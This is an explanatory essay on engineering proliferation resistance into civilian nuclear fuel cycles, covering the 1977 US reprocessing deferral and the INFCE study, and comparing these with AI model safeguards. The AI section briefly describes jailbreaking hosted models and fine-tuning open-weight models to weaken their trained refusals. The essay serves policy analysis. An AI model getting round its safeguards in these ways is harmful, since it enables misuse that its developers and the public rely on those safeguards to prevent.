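# Engineering proliferation resistance into civilian nuclear technology, and its counterparts in AI

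## Dual-use nuclear materials and what "proliferation resistance" means

Proliferation resistance is the degree to which a civilian nuclear system hinders the country that owns it from using it to get nuclear weapons. Governments and laboratories have tried to build it into reactors, fuels and fuel plants since the 1970s. They have lowered the enrichment of reactor fuel, stopped extracting plutonium, relied on used fuel's radiation to keep people away, left plutonium mixed with other elements, and designed plants so that inspectors can monitor what happens inside. AI developers now face a similar problem. A model that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and some developers are trying to build obstacles to such misuse into the model itself.

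### Why reactors and bombs use the same materials

Some heavy atoms split when a neutron hits them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons, which can go on to split other atoms. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more, while a bomb lets it multiply. Both split the same kinds of atoms, which is why civilian nuclear technology poses a proliferation risk. Every nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two most common are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues.

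Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight but hardly at all in chemistry. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to about 5 percent uranium-235. Weapons need far more, which an operator can produce by continuing the same process.

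The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) as uranium enriched to less than 20 percent and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium enriched to 20 percent or more (IAEA, 2022). It classes HEU as "direct use" material, meaning that a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further. LEU is "indirect use" material because it would need more enrichment first.

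Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it whether or not their owners want it. An atom of uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel along with leftover uranium and the fission products, which are the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing extracts it chemically. The standard method, PUREX, yields separated plutonium, which can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. The IAEA classifies plutonium of nearly every isotopic mix as direct-use material, including plutonium from ordinary power stations. The only exception is plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238.

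The fuel cycle is the series of facilities that these materials pass through. Mines extract the ore and mills concentrate it. A conversion plant then puts the uranium into a form suitable for enrichment, an enrichment plant raises its uranium-235 content, and a fabrication plant makes it into fuel. (Some reactors use natural uranium, which skips enrichment.) Spent fuel goes from the reactor into storage. The operator then either eventually buries it, in a once-through cycle, or sends it for reprocessing and puts the recovered plutonium back into a reactor, in a closed cycle.

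Weapon-usable material can first appear at two points in this chain: the enrichment plant, which can make HEU, and the reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium. Some research and naval reactors run on HEU, but that HEU also came from an enrichment plant. A government that holds only ordinary power-reactor fuel, fresh or spent, would still have to enrich or reprocess it to get material for a bomb.

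Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, call access to fissile material the main technical barrier between a state and a nuclear weapon. Civilian programmes can lower that barrier. *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, recounts that India made weapon-grade plutonium in CIRUS, a Canadian-designed reactor, in an officially peaceful programme, and tested a nuclear weapon in May 1974.

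### How much is enough, and who keeps count

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for losses in processing and differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. This "conversion time" assumes that the bomb-maker already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has the rest of the device ready.

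| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU as oxide or another pure compound, or in unused mixed fuel | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| LEU or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

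By these estimates, leaving plutonium in spent fuel rather than storing it as pure oxide lengthens the time a bomb-maker needs from weeks to months. That is a real gain, though a modest one against a government that has prepared. The times in the table assume that all preparations are complete, so a country that still has to build a reprocessing plant would need much longer.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent researchers, estimated that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU that had never been in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the panel counted about 1,100 tonnes of the HEU as in weapons or available for them. Most of the plutonium, about 430 tonnes, came from outside weapon programmes or is covered by a pledge not to use it in weapons. Britain has declared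 116.8 tonnes of plutonium civilian and France 99.5. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes, or about 5,500 significant quantities.

The IAEA uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that states keep such material in peaceful use. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and take samples that could reveal undeclared work. Their job is to detect missing plutonium in time and raise the alarm, but despite the name "safeguards", they cannot physically stop anyone from taking it. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating, but concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance.

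The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections on all its peaceful nuclear material. The five members it recognises as nuclear-weapon states choose which material to open to inspection. Partly for that reason, only 165 of the 430 tonnes of plutonium outside weapon use are under international safeguards or monitoring, and 99 of those tonnes are French plutonium overseen by Euratom, the European inspectorate.

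Guards, fences and staff vetting are classed separately, as physical protection. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) summarizes the strategy for physical protection as "detect, delay, and respond". Each state is responsible for protecting its own sites, and the main treaty on physical protection has no binding provision for international inspectors to check that protection.

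### Two definitions and four threats

Inspectors and guards work against different adversaries, and the official definitions follow that distinction. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on the next generation of reactors, set them out in its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). A nuclear energy system is proliferation-resistant to the extent that it "impedes" a host state that wants nuclear explosives and tries to divert material, make some without declaring it, or misuse the technology. Physical protection is the characteristic that makes it harder for anyone other than the host state to commit sabotage or steal material for nuclear explosives or "dirty bombs" (devices that scatter radioactivity).

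The host state is the country where the plant is located. It owns or controls the buildings, employs or licenses the staff and commands the police, so whether a feature is a serious obstacle depends almost entirely on whether the adversary is that government or someone who has to get past it. Agents of a foreign government who come to steal plutonium fall under physical protection, because they have to get past the host's guards. The word "impedes" also matters, because neither definition requires prevention.

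Analysts commonly test a design against four threats, the first three from the host state:

- Secret diversion: the state removes material that it has declared to the inspectors, all at once or a little at a time, and hides the loss. It might put dummy fuel elements in place of real ones.
- Misuse of a plant: the state secretly makes material that it never declared, for instance by putting extra uranium into a safeguarded reactor and taking it out again once some of it has turned into plutonium.
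- Breakout: the state leaves the treaty or openly violates it, and uses its civilian plants and stocks for weapons without caring who sees.
- Theft: a non-state group takes the material, by force, by stealth or with help from an insider.

The Forum lists one more route, in which a state builds a secret plant solely for weapons, perhaps by copying a civilian one. Barriers inside the declared civilian plant do not block this route, and the state may learn from running that plant how to build the secret one. The Forum's scoring method assesses how well a design would resist each threat if it occurred, but not how likely the threat is.

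Specialists sort obstacles to proliferation into two groups. Intrinsic barriers are part of the material or the engineering, such as low enrichment, a strong radiation field, or a layout that leaves few places to remove material unseen. Extrinsic barriers are institutional, such as inspectors, guards and treaties. In a sales brochure, "proliferation-resistant" tends to suggest intrinsic protection that stays with the hardware no matter who is in government.

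Suppose a reprocessing plant is designed so that its plutonium always comes out mixed with uranium or other heavy elements. A gang that stole a container of the mixture would have to separate the plutonium to get it pure. That would take suitable equipment, people who know how to use it and somewhere to hide while they work. The theft would still be dangerous, but the extra step would add expense, time and chances of getting caught.

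If the adversary is the government that owns the plant, it already has the equipment and the people, and it has no need to hide once it has broken out. Bari, Cheng and colleagues (2009), in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing*, estimated that such a government could convert the plant to make pure plutonium in a few days to a few weeks if it had learned the extra steps beforehand. They added that the IAEA or the UN Security Council might well need that long, or longer, just to negotiate a response. The same barrier gave some advantage against the gang, though how much depended heavily on assumptions about the gang's skills and facilities.

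When a barrier consists of extra work, its value depends on how difficult that work is for the particular adversary. It may be most of the project for a small group but a minor step for a state with a trained workforce and a running plant. A delay is also useful only if somebody acts during it, so a three-week delay is worth little if governments take two months to agree on what to do.

The mixture can still be useful against states before a breakout, while inspectors have access. A government that wanted pure plutonium from this plant would have to change how the plant runs, and Bari and colleagues thought that inspectors might readily notice. The intrinsic barrier then works by forcing a change that the extrinsic one, inspection, can detect. The IAEA's design principles in its *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012) likewise call for combining several intrinsic features and extrinsic measures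 throughout the life of a nuclear energy system. A design feature provides much weaker protection on its own, after the inspectors have left.

### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them by training the model on data, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

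Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests and get back answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them privately and change them. Open release appeals to researchers and to companies that want control over their own systems. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how to govern such models, points out.

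Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an already trained model. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records so that it writes better summaries. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used for the original training, so it is useful to nearly everyone, including people who want to remove a model's restrictions.

Those restrictions are called AI safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model can reveal less of it. Developers who host a model can also use filters to block certain questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Most AI safeguards are meant to stop misuse as it happens, unlike nuclear safeguards, which detect that a state has broken its promises.

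Which of these measures an adversary faces depends on who holds the weights. A user of a hosted model faces all of them, and the usual way around them is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. Someone with a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to weaken the refusals its developer trained in. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that technical safeguards were improving but still significantly limited, and judged misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Researchers who still want to publish weights are therefore seeking tamper resistance, which is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights.

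## The 1977 US halt to commercial reprocessing and why other states did not follow

The surest way to keep separated plutonium out of a civilian nuclear programme is not to reprocess spent fuel. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter adopted that policy for American power reactors and hoped other countries would follow, but the main ones with reprocessing plans refused. Even so, operators today reprocess only about 15 percent of the spent fuel from the world's reactors, and the debate over Carter's decision is largely about how much it contributed to that low share.

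### From India's test to Carter's deferral

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a promise of peaceful use gave little protection once a government had separated plutonium. Canada had supplied the CIRUS reactor, and the United States its heavy water, on condition that India use them peacefully. India separated the reactor's plutonium in its own plant and called the explosion peaceful. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

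Other countries were about to buy reprocessing plants. France was arranging sales to South Korea and Pakistan, and in 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reprocessing and enrichment plants as well as power reactors. US officials suspected that South Korea wanted nuclear weapons. A memorandum in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that they agreed at staff level that the United States should persuade South Korea to abandon the French purchase. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976 under heavy US pressure.

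Domestic policy took longer to change. In mid-1976 Scowcroft and Cannon, two of President Gerald Ford's senior advisers, still recommended that he start work on a federal programme to provide fuel processing in the United States. Ford received different advice later that year. According to another memorandum that the State Department has published, reprocessing was useful but not crucial to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years, which suggested that the country would lose little by giving it up.

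Ford announced his decision on 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election. In the White House's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976), he said American reprocessing should not proceed unless the world found an effective way to overcome the proliferation risk. He also asked other suppliers to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years.

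Carter had come out against reprocessing early in his election campaign. This position let him court antinuclear environmentalists while assuring the industry that he did not oppose reactors, according to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002). In an essay for PBS, the nuclear engineer David Rossin recounts a speech Carter gave in San Diego that September. Carter promised to hold up Barnwell, a large reprocessing plant under construction in South Carolina, until it was needed and safe, and then to allow it only under multinational control.

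President Carter went further than Ford. On 7 April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing and plutonium recycling "indefinitely", and said that the Barnwell reprocessing plant would get neither federal encouragement nor federal money. He also postponed the commercial use of breeder reactors, which convert uranium-238 into plutonium and make more plutonium than they consume. Breeders were the main long-term reason to reprocess, because a country has to extract the plutonium they make before it can use it as fuel. The government would fund research into other fuel cycles and expand uranium enrichment so that it could reliably supply foreign customers with ordinary fuel.

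Carter withheld support from a reprocessing industry that badly needed it, but he did not make reprocessing illegal. The only commercial plant to operate in the United States, at West Valley in New York, ran from 1966 to 1972. Its owner gave it up in 1976 because meeting new safety requirements would have cost too much. Another company had abandoned a second plant without running it. After Carter's announcement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ended its proceedings on plutonium fuel, and Barnwell's private owners had no prospect of a licence or a market. They closed the plant in 1983 without reprocessing any commercial fuel.

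Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor planned for Tennessee, but Congress kept funding it. Congress canceled the project in 1983, after its costs had soared, even though President Ronald Reagan was trying to save it.

Carter relied partly on example, and Rossin's PBS essay says he expected other nations to follow the American lead. The United States had the most reactors, and it would have had difficulty telling a country with three that it did not need plutonium while extracting plutonium itself. But Carter's aims abroad were narrower than people often remember. *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a newspaper report from that month, says he wanted countries such as France and West Germany to stop selling reprocessing plants to others, but did not want to stop them from using the plants they already had.

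### Leverage and the 1978 Act

The United States also had leverage because it enriched much of the uranium used in the non-communist world's reactors, and many of its supply agreements gave it a say over what happened to the spent fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened those terms by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities if they wanted to keep receiving American nuclear exports. It also required the US government to try to renegotiate existing agreements to secure stronger rights, including the right to approve or refuse reprocessing.

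By the end of 1978, American negotiators had held talks with 16 countries, the IAEA and Euratom, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *First Annual Report on Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1979). Officials were reviewing several thousand nuclear export cases a year and had sent more than 100 difficult ones to a special interagency committee. They also stopped sharing waste technology that could help or encourage other countries to reprocess.

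In return, the administration offered a secure fuel supply. It proposed an international fuel bank for countries that lost their supplies through no fault of their own, and studied a national stockpile to back up the bank. It also promoted storage of spent fuel as an alternative to what the department called "premature reprocessing". At home, the government offered to take spent fuel from American utilities, as *An Evaluation of Federal Support of the Barnwell Reprocessing Plant* (1978) describes. This gave utilities less reason to want the fuel reprocessed.

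The working provisions of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act concerned exports and foreign agreements. The domestic halt to reprocessing depended on the president's policy and on the lack of anyone willing to pay for a plant. The Act is still sometimes described as the law that ended American reprocessing, and the Federation of American Scientists argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act is Good Policy 30 Years On* that it committed the country to a once-through fuel cycle.

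### The case from abroad

Paulo Nogueira Batista, who ran Brazil's state nuclear company, made other countries' case for reprocessing unusually bluntly at a conference in Bonn in 1979. *Reconciling Energy Needs and Non-Proliferation* (Batista, Van Doren and colleagues, 1979), the collected conference papers, sets out both sides. Batista argued that recycling spent fuel in ordinary reactors would get about 50 percent more energy out of each tonne of uranium, and that breeders could multiply the energy by 60 to 70. He also said that uranium deposits were even more concentrated geographically than oil, and that from 2000 onwards there would not be enough uranium to fuel the world's reactors over their lifetimes.

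Batista's complaint about treaty rights was angrier. Countries without nuclear weapons had accepted safeguards in the 1950s and agreed in the 1960s to renounce the bomb, in exchange for full access to civilian technology under inspection. Ten years later, the nuclear-weapon states were telling them that enrichment and reprocessing were too dangerous for them to have, while making more and more plutonium for their own warheads. Batista thought this looked like an attempt to defend a privileged position. He had a point about the double standard, but Brazil was poorly placed to make it because it had not joined the treaty whose bargain he was invoking.

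Charles Van Doren, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied mostly that reprocessing could wait. He argued that reactors already planned could run for their whole lives without recycled plutonium. A country could store its spent fuel and reprocess it later, when the radiation had decayed and the work would be easier, so he wanted to call the policy "stow-away" rather than "throw-away". Extracting plutonium before a breeder reactor was ready for it meant paying heavily for a possible later benefit and guarding a stockpile of bomb material in the meantime. Even in ordinary reactors, he said, most experts thought the economic benefit of recycling was marginal at best.

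Van Doren also doubted that inspectors could give enough warning. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in bulk, and some always remains in the equipment, yet inspectors have to notice the loss of a single significant quantity. If the product is already usable in a weapon, an inspector who finds a discrepancy has very little time to warn anyone.

France did not need to argue from the treaty, because it was a nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty and had its own technology. It had invested heavily in reprocessing after the 1973 oil crisis. Pochon (2026) explains in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?* that French planners hoped to extract plutonium from ordinary reactors and use it to start a fleet of breeders, which would free the country from imported fuel. Pochon had a long career in the French nuclear programme and is sympathetic to recycling. The La Hague plant had opened to commercial fuel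 in 1976, and Carter's announcement did not slow its expansion.

West Germany had similar energy plans and a contract with Brazil worth billions of marks to its reactor industry. It refused to cancel the deal, which it had placed under IAEA safeguards, but announced in June 1977 that it would not sell any more reprocessing plants for the time being. France had made a similar announcement the previous December, and in 1978 it backed out of its sale to Pakistan. Both governments went on reprocessing, or planning to, but gave Carter much of what he wanted on exports.

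### Tokai

Japan was the first real test of American leverage. In 1977 it was about to start up a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, built with French help. The plant's spent fuel contained uranium that the United States had enriched. Under the two countries' cooperation agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel only if both governments agreed that safeguards would be effective.

Japan imported nearly all its energy and saw plutonium as the closest it would ever come to a domestic fuel. It had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. The US government had known about the plant for years. Japanese officials also noticed that Carter was not trying to stop reprocessing in Europe, where the United States had no comparable veto.

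American negotiators wanted Japan to change the Tokai plant so that it never produced pure plutonium. Japan objected to the cost and delay of rebuilding a finished plant. Under a compromise reached in September 1977, Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years by the original method. Japan agreed to put off building a facility to convert the plutonium for use in fuel, and to experiment with ways of keeping plutonium mixed with uranium.

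The two governments kept extending the temporary permission, and in 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years. The United States had a legal veto, but Carter was not willing to use it to shut down a close ally's finished plant. The talks had a lasting effect on design. Japan later adopted a process that mixes plutonium with uranium before converting it to oxide, and Pochon notes that its much larger plant at Rokkasho also does this.

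The delays at Rokkasho weaken the energy argument for reprocessing. Construction of the plant, which was meant to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year, began in 1993, and its owner originally hoped to finish in 1997. When Pochon wrote in June 2026, the start date was 2026, but it had been postponed so often that he saw reason to doubt the plant would ever operate.

### THORP

British Nuclear Fuels, the state fuel company, wanted to build the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Windscale, now Sellafield, to reprocess spent fuel from British and foreign reactors. The government sent the proposal to a public inquiry under a judge, Sir Roger Parker, who heard evidence for 100 days in 1977. Opponents of the plant urged him to follow Carter's example.

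Parker concluded that Britain should build the plant. He thought refusing to reprocess other countries' fuel would encourage them to build their own plants, which would be worse for non-proliferation. He also read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as obliging Britain to share the benefits of civilian technology with members that had renounced nuclear weapons. Parliament approved the plan in 1978. Japanese utilities signed large contracts that helped pay for construction.

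Parker's prediction about foreign customers was half right. West Germany gave up its plans for a big domestic plant and sent fuel to Britain and France instead, though more because of public opposition at home than because THORP was available. Japan used the European plants but also built its own.

The energy case for reprocessing fared worse. Britain closed its prototype breeder in 1994, the same year it finished building THORP, so the plant opened with no breeders to use the plutonium it was built to extract. A burst pipe leaked radioactive liquid and shut the plant from 2005 to 2007. By 2018 operating and economic problems had led the government to announce its closure. In January 2025 ministers decided to immobilise and eventually bury Britain's plutonium rather than make fuel from it, as Pochon recounts, so Britain now has to pay to dispose of it.

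### American policy after Carter

Reagan reversed Carter's policy in 1981, but no company built a reprocessing plant. Clements (2024), who directs a campaign group that monitors a federal nuclear site in South Carolina, uses the misleading word "prohibition" to describe the US position on reprocessing since then. In April 2026 a member of the NRC told Congress that the agency could license a reprocessing plant under its existing rules, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The NRC had begun to write special rules for such plants but dropped the effort in 2021 because no company planned to apply.

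In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that the United States "does not encourage the civil use of plutonium", but promised to keep its existing commitments to Western Europe and Japan. President George W. Bush then tried to revive reprocessing through his Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which built no commercial plant. The Federation of American Scientists opposed him in 2008, arguing, as Carter had, that US reprocessing would set the wrong example for the rest of the world.

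President Donald Trump has gone further than Reagan or Bush. His executive order of May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) made reprocessing part of national energy policy. It directed the Energy Department to examine how to move spent fuel from power reactors to a government-owned, privately run reprocessing plant.

In January 2026 the department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). By late July five had come forward: Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana, Idaho and Oklahoma. Natter (2026) reported in *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* that the campuses would combine waste storage with enrichment, reprocessing and fuel fabrication, but that the agreements are not binding.

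In June 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, that would let a company apply for a single combined licence instead of separate permits to build and operate. The rule would leave many technical questions for the agency to settle case by case. It addresses only some of the 23 gaps that NRC staff identified in 2009 in the regulations for reprocessing plants.

The most recent federal funding is for research. On 2 November 2026, eight projects won shares of up to $50 million to develop fuel containing transuranics, the heavy elements such as plutonium that form in a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026). The United States still has no operating commercial reprocessing plant.

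### What happened to reprocessing

| Country | Position in the late 1970s | Commercial reprocessing in 2026 | Civil plutonium owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deferred indefinitely | None, but the government wants it | Little from commercial fuel |
| France | Expanding La Hague | Yes, on a large scale | 99.5 tonnes |
| Britain | Approved THORP | Ended | 116.8 tonnes |
| Japan | Starting up Tokai | Rokkasho long delayed | 44.4 tonnes |
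| Soviet Union, now Russia | Starting up a plant at Mayak | Limited | About 65 tonnes |
| West Germany, now Germany | Planning a large plant | None | Almost none |
| Brazil | Buying German technology | None | None |

Most of Japan's plutonium is still in Britain and France, which separated it under contract. Britain therefore holds more plutonium than it owns, and Pochon puts its total holdings at about 140 tonnes. Van Doren warned about stocks like these, which governments separated for breeders that arrived late or never and now have to guard.

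The world's reactors discharge about 10,500 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and operators reprocess 15 percent of it, or roughly 1,600 tonnes. La Hague alone could reprocess 1,700 tonnes a year. China is reportedly building three plants that could each handle 200 tonnes a year, and hopes to build an 800-tonne plant with France.

Economics explains much of the outcome. Pochon, who would like to see more recycling, says that cost is the main reason no country except France has reprocessed at scale. Prospectors found more uranium than planners had expected in the 1970s and the nuclear industry grew more slowly, so fresh fuel stayed cheap. Reprocessing plants need heavy shielding and complicated equipment, and the breeder reactors that were supposed to justify the plants proved expensive and unreliable. Politics also played a part, as when France closed its big breeder, Superphénix, in 1997 after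 the Socialists formed a coalition with the Greens.

When a country declined to build a reprocessing plant that would have lost money, it is hard to tell whether Carter's example also influenced the decision. The countries that most wanted to reprocess in 1977 went ahead, and those that later stopped did so for reasons of cost, safety or domestic politics. There is better evidence that pressure on suppliers and buyers worked. France and West Germany stopped offering new reprocessing plants for export, and South Korea and Pakistan did not get the ones they had ordered. American abstention may have helped, since Washington could say that it was not asking others to give up something it was doing itself. But the pressure on South Korea came before Ford or Carter had changed policy at home.

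Critics argue that abstention mainly reduced US influence. Batista warned in 1979 that unilateral changes to the rules were destroying the confidence on which nuclear cooperation depended, and a customer that doubts its supplier has a reason to look for another one. American suppliers have lost market share since then. According to Trump's order, 87 percent of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries (Russia and China). But it is hard to blame reprocessing policy for this, because France never stopped reprocessing and has not won that market either.

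South Korea is still the clearest case of American leverage. Seoul sought advance US consent to enrich uranium or reprocess American-origin spent fuel but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment*). In June 2026, the two governments opened formal talks on carrying out a wider set of agreements that their presidents had reached the previous October (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). American negotiators can still withhold consent, but they can no longer tell Seoul that the United States has decided it is better off without reprocessing.

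## The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation and its verdict on technical fixes

When President Carter deferred American reprocessing in April 1977, he also proposed an international study of nuclear fuel cycles, including new ones that might be harder to use for weapons. Western leaders accepted the idea "in principle" at their London summit a month later. The resulting study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Its participants concluded that technical changes to civilian plants could do a great deal to stop thieves but not much to stop governments.

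### Who took part, and on what terms

Forty countries and four international organizations attended the founding conference in Washington, according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). By the end, 66 countries and five organizations had taken part. The Commission of the European Communities' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE)* (1980) lists the United States, the Soviet Union and the main Western reactor exporters as participants. It also lists India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Brazil and Argentina, none of which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

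Eight working groups divided up the subject:

1. supplies of uranium and heavy water
2. enrichment
3. guarantees of long-term supply
4. reprocessing and plutonium
5. fast breeders
6. spent fuel
7. waste
8. advanced fuel cycles and reactors

Countries volunteered to chair the eight working groups. Japan and Britain co-chaired the group on reprocessing while Japan was starting up its Tokai plant and Britain was deciding to build THORP. The United States co-chaired only the group on advanced concepts, with South Korea and Romania. However, an American law professor, Abram Chayes, chaired the committee that coordinated the groups.

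In *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, Skjoldebrand, who coordinated the IAEA's technical contributions, reports that the groups held 134 meetings and produced some 25,000 pages. He says the number of experts is hard to estimate but notes that the agency's mailing list had about 700 names. An *Energy Policy* article, *INFCE and US non-proliferation policy* (1980), gives lower figures: 61 meetings, 519 experts and 46 countries. The IAEA ran the meetings, so its count is probably more accurate.

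Governments with opposing policies could all join INFCE because they risked very little. They agreed at the start that it would be a technical study and not a negotiation, that its results would not commit anyone, and that it would not jeopardize any country's existing fuel-cycle policy. The reports therefore contain no policy recommendations. Every group delivered its report without a dissenting view, but the final communiqué warned that this did not mean every member agreed with every word.

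### The fixes

INFCE considered ten technical measures, which *Summary of INFCE Overview Report* (Hanrahan, 1980) lists for the members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most were versions of four ideas: keeping plutonium mixed with uranium, making the plutonium dangerously radioactive, switching to diluted thorium fuel, or putting the sensitive plants together on one site. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, had assessed the same four ideas a year earlier in *Nuclear Reactor Options To Reduce the Risk of Proliferation* (1979), which explains the weakness of each.

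Co-processing, the mixed-product design discussed earlier, never fully separates plutonium from uranium. GAO thought the extra chemistry might be too difficult for a terrorist group, but the plant's owner could get pure plutonium by slightly changing the operating conditions.

Spiking means adding something to plutonium that gives off penetrating radiation. Plutonium's own radiation is easy to block, so a thief needs only crude shielding to carry it. Engineers proposed leaving some fission products in the plutonium, mixing in other radioactive material, briefly irradiating the finished fuel, or implanting a strong radiation source in it before shipment. GAO thought spiking would significantly reduce the risk of theft. But a state could remove the contaminant in a heavily shielded facility, and a state that reprocesses spent fuel already has one.

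Thorium was a more radical change. It cannot sustain a chain reaction itself, but in a reactor it absorbs neutrons and turns into uranium-233, which makes good fuel and is comparable to plutonium as an explosive. The proposal was to "denature" the uranium-233 by diluting it with natural uranium. The two cannot be separated chemically because both are uranium. A government would need something like an enrichment plant, and in 1979 only a few countries had one. This made denaturing a better barrier against states than co-processing.

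The more natural uranium an operator adds to protect fresh thorium fuel, the more plutonium ends up in the spent fuel. A thorium cycle also needs enriched uranium or plutonium to get started, and the most efficient use of resources requires uranium enriched to about 93 percent, which is weapon material. Nobody had reprocessed thorium fuel commercially, and INFCE did not expect thorium cycles to be ready for the market before 2000. GAO also warned that cheaper enrichment methods would weaken the protection that the added uranium provides. It cited an estimate of only $2 million to $5 million in capital costs for a centrifuge plant big enough for one or two bombs a year, excluding the considerable cost of developing the technology.

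Co-location would put reprocessing and fuel fabrication inside one guarded complex, so plutonium would not travel between sites. GAO noted that the complex could be under international control or in a country that already had nuclear weapons. But power reactors would still be scattered around the world with spent fuel beside them. INFCE looked at putting reactors inside the complex as well and found problems with safety, land, water and public acceptance. It preferred to group only the reprocessing and fabrication plants.

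### CIVEX

On 27 February 1978 the Electric Power Research Institute, the research arm of the American electric utilities, proposed CIVEX, a civilian replacement for PUREX that combined mixing, spiking and co-location in one plant. The plant would keep uranium with the plutonium at every stage, leave in enough fission products to make the mixture deadly to approach, and turn it into new fuel in the same building. The fuel was meant for breeder reactors, which tolerate those impurities better than ordinary reactors do.

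The institute's journal called the joint project with Britain "a diversion-proof plutonium fuel cycle" in the subtitle of its article *Civex*. The Heritage Foundation's *CIVEX Fuel Cycle* (1978) called it "the solution to nuclear proliferation". Both organizations hoped it would rescue the breeder reactor from Carter's policy.

The case for CIVEX as a protection against theft was strong, since anyone who seized the fuel without heavy shielding would receive a fatal dose. The case that it would also hinder governments rested on its proponents' estimate that a state would need four to five months to get weapon material out of a CIVEX plant, because it would have to rebuild parts of the plant first. The Heritage Foundation added that the builders would leave no room for the extra equipment, and that radioactive contamination would make alterations very difficult.

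Four or five months would be a real improvement on PUREX, but the figure came from the process's promoters and was for a plant nobody had built. Each feature had worked in the laboratory, but no one had run them together, and the institute itself thought commercial use was at least ten years away.

Instead of converting the CIVEX plant, a government could also build a small reprocessing plant somewhere else, and GAO cited an estimate that one would cost less than $25 million. The Heritage Foundation counted six countries that already had PUREX plants and fifteen more that could build one. It replied that a country with a PUREX plant would have no need to divert CIVEX fuel. That is true, but it means that CIVEX would not have stopped any of those 21 countries. CIVEX might have prevented a sudden decision to seize weapon material from a civilian plant, which is a much smaller claim than the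 one in the Heritage Foundation's title.

### The verdict

INFCE's overview reached the same conclusion about technical measures in general. According to Hanrahan's summary, they can make theft much less likely but have "only a limited influence" on whether states get nuclear weapons. Safeguards were more important than technical measures, and institutional measures potentially were too. The European Commission read the reports the same way, ranking institutions first in importance and effectiveness, then safeguards, then technology.

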